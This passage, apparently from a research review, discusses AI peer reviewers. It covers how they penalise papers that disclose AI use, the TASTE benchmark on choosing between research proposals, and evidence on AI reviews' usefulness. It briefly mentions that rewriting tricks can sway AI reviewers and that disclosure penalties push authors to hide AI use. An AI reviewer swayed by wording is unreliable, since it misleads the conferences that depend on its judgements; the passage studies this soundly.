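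### Statements about the use of AI

Many conferences now require authors to say how they used AI, which is another kind of candour. Leysen and colleagues tested how much this disclosure hurts a paper in review by changing only the AI-use statement in 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. The statements ranged from no AI use, to help with writing, code or research, to an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments, to an AI that did everything. Six AI reviewers wrote 23,652 reviews.

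Admitting to AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference, with changes ranging from −0.07 to +0.13 points on a ten-point scale. The next table shows the results when the statement gave AI a larger role and the reviewer gave a rating without writing a review first.

| Reviewer | AI agent ran the experiments | AI did everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | −0.11 | −2.42 |
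| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.52 |

All six reviewers significantly penalised papers that AI had supposedly produced alone. Only Jev (a model that returns probabilities instead of text), Sonnet and Argon significantly penalised the use of an agent. Writing a review before giving the rating usually reduced the penalty, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash it cut the largest one from 4.12 points to 0.51.

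Even small penalties can change decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference where one AI reviewer accepts the 27.4% of papers it rates highest, and one accepted author then admits to using an agent. With Sonnet's ratings, this author's paper was 18 percentage points more likely to be rejected than if Sonnet had rated it again without the admission. The increase was 16 points with Argon and 13 with Jev.

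Leysen and colleagues consider this a bias because the reviewers lowered the ratings without checking the code or data. The lower ratings could also be reasonable if experiments run by agents contain more mistakes than others. The researchers used only one wording for each level of AI use. Of the statements that admitted AI use, only the one saying that AI did everything had no author taking responsibility for the work, and reviewers might have been reacting to that lack of responsibility.

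The penalty, fair or not, gives authors a reason to understate what AI did, and many already do. Leysen and colleagues cite a study of journals in early 2025 that found about 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. If more authors hide their use of agents, reviewers will learn even less from disclosure statements about which experiments need checking.

### Choosing between proposals by the same writer

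Good presentation seems to be the easiest part of research for AI to imitate. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI research proposals with human papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The AI proposals were closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer who judges by presentation will therefore tend to overrate AI proposals.

One way to test whether AI reviewers can judge substance is to give them proposals from a single writer. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals, which experienced safety researchers scored from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. A model has to pick the proposal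 the researchers preferred in each pair.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would be right 77% of the time. Fable 5's preference therefore multiplies the odds that a proposal is the researchers' choice by 1.5, while a researcher's preference multiplies them by about 3.3. A model guessing at random would score at least 60% about 4% of the time, and Fable 5 was the best of several models, so its result could be luck. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best models at general agent tasks, scored near chance.

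These results are poor for models that can do work that looks much harder, and the test may be part of the reason. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models also seemed to pay too much attention to how well a proposal answered its prompt. On 74 pairs of proposals that answered different prompts, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. Having one writer also makes the proposals similar in form but not identical, and Baig and colleagues didn't measure the remaining differences.

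The right answers in TASTE are expert opinions about proposals that nobody carried out. When Si, Hashimoto and Yang had researchers try out ideas, scores from before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, so experts who agree about a proposal can easily all be wrong. A benchmark could use experimental results as the right answers instead, but it might measure a different skill, since predicting whether an experiment will work is easier to score than deciding whether a safety problem is worth studying.

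### The case for AI reviews

Baumann and colleagues describe a large survey in which participants in AAAI's 2026 trial preferred AI reviews to human reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. Participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors, and they saw them as an addition to human reviews.

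A survey can't show whether the AI reviews were right. In the experiment by Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, researchers gave higher scores to reviews that the team had padded without adding substance, so the AAAI participants may partly have rewarded reviews for looking thorough. Still, authors know their own papers well and can often tell whether a reported error is real.

AI reviews can also lead to real improvements. *LLM-REVal* checked 174 problems that AI reviewers had raised in one version of a paper but not in the next, leaving out those that needed more than a change to the text. Two people judged that the revisions had fixed 81 of them, or 47%. An author can ignore a bad suggestion, so a review that is right half the time can still be useful as advice, but it would be much more dangerous as a reason to reject a paper.

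Human review is a low standard for AI reviewers to beat. When NeurIPS had separate groups review the same papers in 2021, each group rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Baumann and colleagues reply that human reviewers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when a conference combines several reviews. AI reviewers make many of the same mistakes as each other, so adding more reviewers won't remove a shared preference for bold claims, and a rewriting trick that works on one may work on the others.

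Leysen and colleagues would use AI reviewers mainly for tedious checks, such as reproducing results and finding mistakes in references, and leave judgements of importance to people. This makes sense because others can verify the results. The AI reviewers in the rewriting and disclosure experiments read papers without rerunning the research, so they had little evidence besides the authors' account. An AI reviewer that runs the code and examines the data might depend much less on wording. Researchers could check this with the test suggested earlier for human referees: planting errors in the code and varying how bold the claims are.
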